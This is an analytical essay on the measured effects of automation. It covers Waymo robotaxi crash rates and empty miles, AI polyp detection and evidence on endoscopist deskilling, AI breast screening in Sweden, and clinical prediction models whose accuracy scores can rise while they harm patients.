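Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, excluding freeways, which Waymo did not yet use. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

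Weighting the human crash rates by Waymo's miles in each city still gives a 67% reduction. This adjusts for differences in where the cars drove, since more than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, while the human total comes mostly from Phoenix and Los Angeles.

The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one, but that is based on two crashes. The San Francisco comparison is probably unfair to Waymo, because its cars stayed mostly within the dense city while the human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas. Injury crashes in San Francisco were about 76% less frequent, though there were only five of them.

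Waymo's own figures are more recent and adjust for the parts of each city where its cars drive. They cover 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and show 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The company has an interest in the result, but it uses public crash reports and lists the ones it counted, so outsiders can check its work. These results can't be applied to other operators. Teoh and colleagues could assess only Waymo because its competitors do not publish enough data on their mileage.

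Waymo's injury rate per mile looks better partly because some of its cars crash with no passengers to hurt. In the institute's sample, 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody on board. Teoh and colleagues note that having fewer people at risk may still benefit the population, but that extra robotaxi traffic could shrink or reverse that benefit.

### Miles with nobody on board

California requires robotaxi companies to report how far their cars drive while waiting for a request, heading to a pick-up and carrying a passenger. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) adds up Waymo's reports from August 2023 to December 2025. The cars drove 86.3 million miles on 13.8 million trips and carried a passenger for 53.6% of those miles. The other 40 million miles were empty.

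The share of miles driven with a passenger rose as the service grew, from only 36% in the first month to 55–57% by mid-2025, where it stayed for the rest of the year. Empty miles per trip fell from 5.1 to 2.8. With more cars and customers, the nearest car was closer to each pick-up, and the average wait between trips dropped to about 18 minutes. The miles that cars drove while waiting for a request showed no clear trend.

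Waymo has cited falling empty miles in its defence, and empty miles per trip did fall by 45%. Over the same period, the number of trips grew by 15% a month on average, doubling about every five months, so total empty mileage rose steeply. Much of the recent improvement in the ratio of passenger miles to empty miles on a typical trip also came from longer rides, as the service expanded into suburbs and onto freeways.

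Human-driven ride-hailing has the same problem. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that Uber and Lyft cars run empty for more than 40% of their miles, close to Waymo's 43–45%. The gap may be wider in New York. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo’ Traffic* reports a calculation by researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans, which has the same parent company as Streetsblog. They calculated that a Waymo in California drives 0.71 empty miles for every mile with a passenger, compared with 0.49 for ride-hailing cars in New York. If those rates held, replacing a ride-hailing trip with a robotaxi trip would add 15% to the distance driven.

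A Waymo policy manager objects, in Streetsblog USA's *We Have More in Common with Urbanists Than You Might Think* (2026), that California's rate does not apply to a much denser city, where the next passenger is usually closer. The criticism is fair, but density also makes parking scarcer, which could increase empty driving. In California, robotaxis spend about 58% of their empty time parked, and the Hunter College report estimates that each 1% reduction in parked time would add 1.5% to empty driving. Waymo's preferred solution is permission to wait at the kerb. University researchers who modelled this at the company's request found that it would cut empty miles by more than 60%.

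The policy manager also points out that Waymo owns its cars and so pays for every empty mile, whereas Uber and Lyft leave that cost to their drivers. This gives Waymo a reason to reduce empty driving, but not to consider the delay its cars cause other people, which is an externality. If cheaper operation lowers fares, it will also attract more passengers.

These figures all describe how Waymo's fleet operates. They cannot show how much total travel has risen, because California's mileage reports do not record what the passengers would otherwise have done.

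### A chauffeur for 43 households

In *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022) gave 43 households in the Sacramento area a personal chauffeur to see how people might travel if they owned a self-driving car. Nine households had the chauffeur for two weeks and the other 34 for one week, for 60 hours a week. The chauffeur drove one of the family's own cars and could run errands or drive the car home without passengers. The families paid for fuel, parking and tolls as usual. The researchers tracked the families' travel with phones and GPS devices, and compared it with weeks when they had no chauffeur.

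The households' total vehicle miles rose by 60%. According to the study's summary, trips with no passenger made up over half of the increase, but the detailed results put them at 47.5%. The share exceeds half only if it includes the 6.1% from trips that carried just children, or friends and relatives from outside the household. Most of the empty driving was to pick someone up or to return home, often because parking downtown was expensive. Without the empty trips, miles still rose by 33%. Public transport trips fell by about 70%.

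The increase varied widely between groups. Retired people's mileage rose by 121%. Families with children drove only 18% more, perhaps because their schedules were the least flexible, and their mileage fell by 10% if empty trips are excluded. Households that had driven least before the experiment increased their mileage most.

The exact figure is uncertain and could be too high or too low. Having a free chauffeur for a week was a novelty, and a third of participants admitted moving some activities into that week. Leaving out trips that began or ended outside the region lowers the increase from 60% to 44%. The volunteers were also unusually keen on the technology, with two-thirds saying they couldn't wait for self-driving cars. But 70% said they would have used a real self-driving car more. Some had skipped trips to avoid inconveniencing the chauffeur, and others had wanted to go out when nobody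 was on duty.

The experiment also measured only how households responded to having the new car themselves, not how they would respond if everyone else had one too. Forty-three households are too few to congest Sacramento's roads, so they got the extra convenience without the extra traffic. If everybody had such a car, slower roads would discourage some of the additional trips. Even a much larger sample of this kind would have the same limitation.

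### Forecasts and measurements

Most estimates for whole cities come from models. Lopez (2026) reports in *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag* that a meta-analysis by Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly of the University of Texas at Arlington found an average increase in vehicle miles of 5.95%. The increase was about 5.3% for shared vehicles and 6.9% for unshared ones. According to Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2026), the analysis covered 26 studies, and Mattingly thinks that even an increase of this size could jam important intersections.

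Riggs (2026), in *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs*, re-examined the studies that Naz and Mattingly used and found that most were simulations, often built on travel surveys from before ride-hailing became common. These models typically assume that self-driving cars make travel less of a burden, so they almost automatically predict more travel. Few of the studies used real data on passengers, prices or how a fleet improves with experience. Riggs points to Waymo, where the share of miles driven empty has fallen from about 63% to 44% since 2023.

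Riggs is right that a simulation cannot confirm its own premise. An average of 26 such results is no more reliable than the assumptions they share, and the two decimal places in 5.95% mean very little. But the Waymo data measure how efficiently a fleet runs, so they can't show that self-driving cars won't add miles. A fleet with no empty miles could still attract people who would otherwise have taken the bus or stayed at home. The chauffeur experiment measured that kind of change in real households and found a much larger increase than the average simulation did. However, it studied private cars, which Waymo doesn't sell to households, so its result may not apply to Waymo's fleet.

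A survey asking robotaxi passengers which trips their rides replaced, combined with traffic counts from before and after the service arrives, would help most. Until that data is available, a planner can reasonably expect some increase in miles driven but should not put much trust in any particular number.

### Total crashes and total traffic

The conclusion about crashes does not require a precise forecast of miles driven. With crashes per mile down by 68%, the new rate is 0.32 times the old one, so miles would have to rise to about 3.1 times their old level (1/0.32) to cancel the gain. Across the confidence interval, this break-even point ranges from 2.5 to 4 times the old level.

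| Change in miles | Change in total crashes | Share of the safety gain cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | −68% | 0% |
| +5.95% (average in the meta-analysis) | −66% | 3% |
| +60% (chauffeur experiment) | −49% | 28% |
| +212.5% | None | 100% |
| +300% | +28% | 141% |

The table assumes that self-driving cars do all the driving, that they all perform as well as Waymo's, and that crashes per mile do not change as traffic increases. The result also depends heavily on the per-mile reduction in crashes. If the true reduction were only the 35% measured in San Francisco, a 60% rise in miles would leave total crashes 4% higher. But the 35% estimate is based on 25 crashes and the mismatched comparison area, so this result is more useful as a warning about less capable operators than as a forecast for Waymo.

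A threefold rise in miles sounds remote for a whole city. For an individual trip, however, it depends on what the robotaxi replaces. At Waymo's recent rate, with passengers on board for 56% of miles, a one-mile ride requires about 1.79 miles of driving. Human ride-hailing, at 40% empty, requires about 1.67. If one assumes that ride-hailing drivers crash as often as other people, the effects per mile of passenger travel are as follows:

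| What the passenger would otherwise have done | Car miles before | Car miles with a robotaxi | Change in crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven their own car | 1 | 1.79 | −43% |
| Used human-driven ride-hailing | 1.67 | 1.79 | −66% |
| Taken a bus that runs anyway, or stayed at home | 0 | 1.79 | All of them are additional |

If every robotaxi ride replaces either a private car trip or no car trip, total crashes fall as long as at least 57% of robotaxi passenger miles would otherwise have been driven in private cars. Below that share, a fleet of much safer cars would increase the number of crashes. For injury crashes, which are 81% less frequent per mile, the threshold is about 34%. These thresholds are probably easy to meet in a city where most people drive, but may not be in a district where most passengers would otherwise have walked or taken the underground.

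Better driving does little to offset the traffic added by a robotaxi's extra miles, because the car takes up roughly as much road as any other. Someone who switches from their own car to a Waymo for the same journey adds 79% to the distance driven, and other people on the road bear most of the resulting delay. The delay depends on when and where the extra driving takes place, since an empty car at three in the morning holds up almost nobody. If miles rose by 60%, a city could have about half as many crashes but much worse congestion.

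Extra travel also benefits the people who do it. One participant in the chauffeur experiment could not drive because of a disability and relied on public transport for every trip. With the chauffeur, their one-hour commute took half as long, and they travelled twice as far for social activities. Their car mileage rose from almost nothing to about 350 miles a week. A planner who looks only at total vehicle miles would count this travel as the same kind of loss as an equal distance driven by empty cars going home to avoid a parking fee.

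## AI help in cancer screening and the skills of the doctors who use it

AI software that helps doctors spot disease may lead them to look less carefully themselves. Trials usually compare examinations with AI against examinations without it, on the assumption that the unaided examinations show how well doctors performed before they had AI. If regular use has made doctors worse at working alone, this comparison exaggerates the benefit, and patients examined without AI are worse off than before AI was introduced. Most of the evidence on this comes from colonoscopy.

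### How the software works and how doctors score it

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the camera back. The aim is to find and remove small growths called polyps, especially adenomas, the kind from which bowel cancer typically develops. Doctors miss 20–26% of adenomas in routine practice, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* (2026).

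Detection software is a neural network trained on large sets of labelled colonoscopy images. It analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and the doctor decides what to do about it. The software can only mark what the camera shows, so a polyp behind a fold stays hidden unless the doctor exposes it. (Software that forecasts a patient's future raises a different problem, which the next section covers.)

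Hospitals measure the quality of this work by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards. The measure is crude, because a doctor who finds one of a patient's five adenomas scores the same as one who finds all five.

In randomised trials the software clearly raises this rate. *Polyp detection with colonoscopy assisted by the GI Genius artificial intelligence endoscopy module* (Seager, Sharp and colleagues, 2024) reports the COLO-DETECT trial of 2,032 patients in 12 English hospitals. Doctors found adenomas in 56.6% of patients with the software and 48.4% without it. They found an average of 1.56 adenomas per examination with the software and 1.21 without it. Medtronic, which sells GI Genius, funded the trial, but the result is typical. The European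 Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's position statement, *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, reports an average detection rate of 44.7% with software and 36.7% without across 44 trials with more than 30,000 patients.

### Four Polish centres before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced a system called ENDO-AID at the end of 2021. The centres were part of the ACCEPT trial, in which the software was on for some days and off for others. Their doctors therefore still did some colonoscopies without help, and the researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after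 the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the software.

The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. Before their centres introduced the software, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients (22.4%) examined on days when the software was off. This was a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed it. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four of the doctors improved.

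On days when the software was on, the rate was 25.3% (186 of 734). A trial run only in those months would therefore have appeared to show a 2.9-point gain from AI, even though both rates were lower than before. Experimenters call it interference when treating some participants changes the results of the others, which makes comparing the two groups misleading. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that interference inflated the benefit measured in earlier randomised trials, if doctors who had grown used to AI also examined the comparison group.

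Their explanation is that doctors come to rely on the software and become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the software was running. This supports the claim that doctors come to rely on the software, but it is still a guess that the habit persists when the software is off.

### Doubts about the Polish result

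Other changes at the centres in those months could also explain the fall. Their workload rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity for patients on the waiting list. Busier doctors may spend less time on each inspection, but the study has no data on inspection times. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this omission important.

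The later group also included more men and more sedated patients, which should have raised the detection rate, but its patients were slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Adjusting for age and sex accounts for only some of these differences, since the reason for the examination is missing from the records in 37% of cases. Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, because the centres that started with the highest rates dropped the most. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen male doctors, whose smaller fall could be chance.

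The detection rate with AI is another reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (2026), which pools 48 trials, estimates that ENDO-AID raises detection by 26%. If so, doctors who found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the software would, with their skills intact, have found them in about 20% of the same patients without it (25.3/1.26). They found them in 22.4% of the later patients they examined without it. On this reckoning, the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, which would explain the fall in detection without any loss of skill. The argument fails if trials overstate the benefit of the software, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect, or if months of reliance make doctors less thorough even when it is on. The Polish data can't show which explanation is right.

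Other critics accept the finding but question how bad it is. In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may shift their attention from scanning for polyps to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the software off, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

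In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the study hypothesis-generating and say that better trials must first determine whether the effect is real. That seems a fair assessment of the evidence.

### Later evidence on lost skill

Mori also worked on the closest thing to a replication, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with GI Genius, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

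| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 past colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In Norway, only the less experienced doctors found more with AI. After the AI was gone, neither they nor the experienced doctors differed significantly from their starting point. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.69 times their earlier level. The 95% interval for the same ratio in Norway runs from 0.76 to 1.12 for the experienced doctors and from 0.79 to 1.34 for the others, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely.

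But the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days of the same week, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. Their score also ignores polyps under 5 mm, so it would miss a decline in detecting only those. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase.

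As in Poland, doctors in a Japanese study used AI for some patients and not others, but this study followed them for three years. Their detection rates without AI did not fall, and doctors who started with high rates improved, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025). The study covered a single centre, and its team included developers of the software. The doctors could also have improved for other reasons over three years.

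Beginners who train with AI may never acquire the skill themselves, though the evidence is mixed. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that Polish trainees who learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, but the study followed only six endoscopists. In programming, Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had learned, compared with 67% for those without one. Lenharo also mentions accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade and, when it was taken away, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

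### How much AI use would make up for lost skill

Suppose that doctors use AI in a share a of examinations. Let w be the detection rate with AI, u the rate without it once AI has become routine, and r the rate before it arrived. Overall detection is then

a × w + (1 − a) × u

and it exceeds the old rate r when

a > (r − u) / (w − u)

The numerator is the skill that doctors have lost, and the denominator is the gap between aided and unaided work.

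| Rates used | Before AI (r) | With AI (w) | Without AI, later (u) | Share of AI use needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish study | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Impossible (207%) |
| COLO-DETECT, no skill lost | 48.4% | 56.6% | 48.4% | Any |
| COLO-DETECT, unaided rate falls by 6 points | 48.4% | 56.6% | 42.4% | 42% |
| COLO-DETECT, unaided rate falls by 21%, as in Poland | 48.4% | 56.6% | 38.2% | 55% |
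| COLO-DETECT, comparison group had already lost 6 points | 54.4% | 56.6% | 48.4% | 73% |

With the Polish rates, AI can't make up the loss even if doctors use it in every examination. The centres used it in 53% of examinations, and their overall rate was 24.0%. With the English rates, moderate use is enough to make up the loss, even if the loss of skill is real. The last row applies Budzyń and colleagues' suspicion about trials to COLO-DETECT, though there is no direct evidence that its comparison group had lost any skill. In every row where AI can make up the loss, the risk comes from using it in only some examinations. A hospital that buys one device for four examination rooms could lose more in the three rooms without it than it gains in the room with it.

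A better test would give AI to some hospitals and not to others, then count all their examinations, including those in which doctors leave the software off. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test in the US health system for military veterans. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 randomly chosen sites that received GI Genius, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 sites that did not. The net gain of 4.9 points is smaller than in most trials, but it already includes the effect of any skill the doctors lost, because the comparison sites had not received the devices.

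The study is therefore the strongest evidence that AI raises detection across a whole system. It doesn't show that doctors' skills were unaffected, because the researchers had no record of which examinations used the software. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that in a survey of 124 of the doctors, about three-quarters said they used it in more than 80% of screening and follow-up colonoscopies. At 80% use, a six-point loss in detection in the remaining examinations would lower the overall rate by only 1.2 points. If the software failed for a month, patients would face the six-point loss in every examination.

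### Whether finding more polyps prevents cancer

AI raises the detection rate, but its benefit in preventing cancer is much less certain. Most of the extra adenomas are small, and a clinical expert told a committee of NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatments, that fewer than 0.1% of polyps under 5 mm become cancer. In the pooled trials in the European statement, doctors found advanced growths in slightly more patients when they used AI (12.7%) than when they did not (11.5%). But for GI Genius alone, *Effectiveness of the GI Genius Computer-Aided Detection System Versus Standard Colonoscopy* found no difference in advanced adenomas across three trials. In the veterans' hospitals, doctors using AI did not find significantly more cancers.

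The detection rate predicts cancer risk partly because careful doctors find more adenomas. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) argues that software could break this link, because it raises the rate by pointing out tiny adenomas already in view without making the inspection more thorough. The letter also suggests that the boxes the software draws distract doctors from more dangerous growths. In the Japanese three-year study, doctors working without AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often as those using it. But that study did not assign patients at random, and the randomised trials show no such harm. The letter's full title states as fact that AI makes doctors find fewer invasive cancers, which its evidence does not establish.

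The same reasoning makes the Polish result less alarming, because if it matters little that AI finds more small adenomas, it also matters little that doctors miss some. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was almost the same before (0.062) and after (0.063), and the doctors found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second.

Extra detection has a cost, because doctors ask patients with adenomas to come back for more colonoscopies. A simulation behind the European statement estimates what would happen to 10,000 people over ten years if their doctors used AI:

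- 71 would develop bowel cancer instead of 82.
- 13 would die of it instead of 15.
- 635 more would need follow-up colonoscopies.

That is about 58 extra people in follow-up for each cancer prevented. The first two estimates rest on the assumption that a higher detection rate from AI protects patients as much as a higher rate from a better doctor, which the critics dispute. The follow-up burden is easier to believe. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a trial of 1,356 people in Taiwan, found a significant gain in detection in only one subgroup. That gain came from tiny adenomas and led to more intensive follow-up.

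Follow-up colonoscopies also take appointments that other patients could have had. Where clinics are already full, those patients wait longer, and some of them may have cancer. A trial that scores each examination separately can't detect this externality. NICE's committee noted in its draft guidance that the economic model had left out the extra follow-up.

Three expert panels reached different conclusions from much the same evidence. Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues (2025), in *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*, advise against routine use, because the benefits are small and uncertain while many patients would bear the burden. The European panel voted 13 to 6 in favour, reasoning that most patients who have already agreed to a colonoscopy would accept extra follow-up for a small chance of avoiding cancer. Both panels call their recommendations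 weak. The American Gastroenterological Association, in *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*, makes no recommendation for or against. The panels mostly disagree about how to weigh a small, uncertain benefit against a likely burden, and better detection software would not resolve that. Data on cancers and deaths would help, and *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026) points to the ACCEPT trial as a future source.

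### Breast screening in Sweden

AI has done better in breast screening. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results of a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women (*The Lancet*, January 2026). Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without AI, and the number of false alarms did not rise. Interim results had shown that AI cut reading work by 44%.

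The way the programme used the software helps to explain this. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read the low-risk images, and two read the high-risk ones, with the software's marks to guide them. This saved work by cutting second readings that rarely find anything, and radiologists could give their closest attention to the women most likely to have cancer. Because the software scored images for the whole AI group, a in the formula above was practically 1, and the skill of unaided radiologists had almost no effect on the result. False alarms did not increase, so the programme did not have to recall more healthy women for further tests, and the gain did not bring the follow-up burden seen in colonoscopy.

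The trial did not test how well radiologists read alone after months with AI. They would need that skill if the software broke down, or to notice when it started making mistakes. Fewer readings also mean less practice. The trial assigned women, not radiologists, to the two groups. If the same radiologists read for both, any loss of skill would have lowered the comparison figure of 73.8% and made AI look better. Budzyń and colleagues suspect this happened in colonoscopy trials.

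The trial also did not show that fewer women die. The best early sign would be a fall in cancers that appear between screening rounds, since these are the ones that screening missed or that grew quickly. They were 12% less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Suppose the comparison group had 100 cancers, about 74 found at screening and 26 between rounds. With AI, 12% fewer would leave 23 between rounds, and since 80.5% of the AI group's cancers were found at screening, that group would have about 95 found at screening. So screening with AI found about 21 more cancers, but only 3 fewer appeared before the next round. Some of the other 18 would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused trouble, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily.

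## An accurate medical forecast that leads to worse treatment

Some medical software forecasts a patient's future health, such as the chance of surviving six months or of having a heart attack, whereas screening software looks for disease the patient already has. Hospitals often give a treatment only to patients whose forecast is above a certain threshold. An accurate forecast can still lead to poor treatment decisions, yet *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) reports that most forecasting models go into use based on their accuracy alone.

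### Predicting an outcome and predicting what a treatment would change

A model that predicts outcomes learns from past records how similar patients fared under the care that doctors gave at the time. To choose a treatment, a doctor needs to know the difference it would make:

p(Y₁ = 1 | X) − p(Y₀ = 1 | X)

Here X is what the doctor knows about the patient, and the two terms are the chances of survival with and without the treatment. Records never show the same person's outcome both ways. A patient with a poor forecast may gain a great deal from treatment or nothing, and the forecast doesn't show which. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) warns that models can be excellent at forecasting outcomes under existing care and still fail when doctors use them to predict what a treatment would do.

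*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so patients who have them lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, and in this example the slow-growing ones don't respond at all.

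Some invented survival rates make it possible to calculate the harm:

| Patients | Forecast from past records | Survivors when everyone got radiotherapy | Survivors under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| 100 with fast-growing tumours | 40% | 40 | 20 |
| All 200 | | 100 | 80 |

Twenty more people die within six months, and the 100 who still get radiotherapy suffer its side effects without benefiting from it. The direct effect of the forecasts is zero because they change survival only if doctors change treatment, so the whole loss is a response effect.

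### How the accuracy score can rise

Researchers usually judge a model like this by its discrimination, which is how well it ranks patients. The standard score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

With only two groups, the AUC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors who had the good forecast and the share of non-survivors who had the bad one. Before the new rule, both shares were 60 out of 100, so the AUC was 0.60. Afterwards, 60 of the 80 survivors had the good forecast (75%) and 80 of the 120 patients who died had the bad one (67%), so the AUC rose to 0.71. A hospital that monitored this score would conclude that the model was working better than before.

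Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this under simple assumptions. A single yes-or-no feature divides the patients into two groups. Doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and now treat only the group whose forecast is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment harms neither group, reserving it for patients with a good forecast never lowers the AUC, however accurate the model was initially. So when everyone used to get a treatment that works, the rule harms the patients who lose it without lowering the AUC. In simulations, this happened with treatment effects of ordinary size, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

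Whether a rise is good or bad news depends on the earlier policy and on who gets treatment now:

| Earlier policy | New rule | Whose treatment changes | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat those with a good forecast | Bad forecast | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Treat those with a good forecast | Good forecast | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat those with a bad forecast | Good forecast | Benefit | Harm |
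| Treat no one | Treat those with a bad forecast | Bad forecast | Harm | Benefit |

The AUC rises when the outcomes of the two groups move further apart, and only one group's treatment has changed. If treatment changed for the patients with a bad forecast, a higher AUC means they now do even worse; if it changed for those with a good forecast, they now do even better. The radiotherapy example is in the first row. The last row covers the many models that warn doctors about high-risk patients. Successful treatment of these patients brings the two groups' outcomes closer together, which lowers the AUC and makes the model look worse.

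Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for reviewing models that hospitals have already introduced without a proper trial. A new drug or a different mix of patients could also change the AUC, and the table would then lead to the wrong conclusion.

### Calibration before and after

The other common test is calibration, which measures whether the percentages are right. If a model is calibrated, about 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. The second main result is that a model can be calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it only if it has changed no group's outcome. For each group, either the treatment stayed the same or the treatment made no difference. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

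The theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts, so "useless" is too strong. If the hospital had instead given radiotherapy only to patients with fast-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 60% and 40% and the model would have remained calibrated. But 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not improve their survival.

In the original example, a calibration check would at least have revealed that something had changed, since only 20% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival survived. Survival below the forecast suggests harm, and survival above it suggests benefit. But checking survival against the forecast is a before-and-after comparison, with the same weakness as the one in the Polish colonoscopy study.

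Regulators' guidance does not address the problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that American and European documents on monitoring medical AI focus mostly on predictive performance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) objects that clinicians often check performance by hand and only sporadically. More frequent checks would catch a model that had stopped working, but they would not distinguish a harmful model from a helpful one.

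### What happens when developers retrain the model

Developers often respond to a drop in accuracy by retraining the model on recent patients, which can make the harm permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on older records predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Patients like this one no longer get ECMO, and they die, so the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for the next one. Even if ECMO improves, the records won't show it, because nobody in this group receives it.

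Retraining can also damage a model that works. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a system that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If doctors respond to a warning with fluids and drugs and the patient's blood pressure does not drop, the warning looks like a false alarm. If 60 of 100 flagged patients would have deteriorated without treatment, and treatment prevents this in half of them, the share of correct warnings appears to fall from 60% to 30%.

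In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this with a published model based on hospital records. The AUC fell as doctors treated more of the flagged patients and as the treatment worked better, even though the model identified at-risk patients as well as before. They propose estimating how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and adding them back before scoring the model. This recovered the true scores in simulations, but it requires a sound estimate of the treatment's effect. Hospitals could instead withhold warnings about randomly chosen patients, but Ansari and colleagues consider this ethically difficult once doctors depend on the warnings.

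Research on forecasts that change what they forecast is called performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which each new model shifts the data and so requires another, and says the field looks for models that perform well on the data they bring about. That is the wrong target for patients. The 0% forecast for ECMO meets it perfectly because everyone who gets that forecast dies.

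*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how well a model can generalise when its predictions influence the outcomes. In the worst case, the people in the developers' sample behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. The paper also finds a trade-off between using a model to change the world and using it to learn about the world.

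### Brain haemorrhage and cardiac arrest

The best-documented clinical example is the ICH Score, a simple points system that involves no AI. Doctors use it to judge the severity of bleeding inside the brain. It adds points for a large bleed, a low level of consciousness, an age of 80 or over, and bleeding in certain parts of the brain. Among the patients researchers used to develop it, 72% of those with three points and 97% of those with four died within 30 days. But doctors often limit treatment early when a patient seems unlikely to survive, and the score doesn't account for the deaths this causes.

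*Full medical support for intracerebral hemorrhage* (Morgenstern, Zahuranec and colleagues, 2015) followed 109 patients at five US hospitals. Doctors planned to give all of them full treatment for at least the first five days. The score implied that 50% would die within 30 days, but only 20.2% did. Patients with higher scores still died more often, so the score ranked them correctly, but the death rates it predicted were far too high. After 90 days, 27% had died and about 21% were bedridden and needed constant care, but 30% could at least walk unaided.

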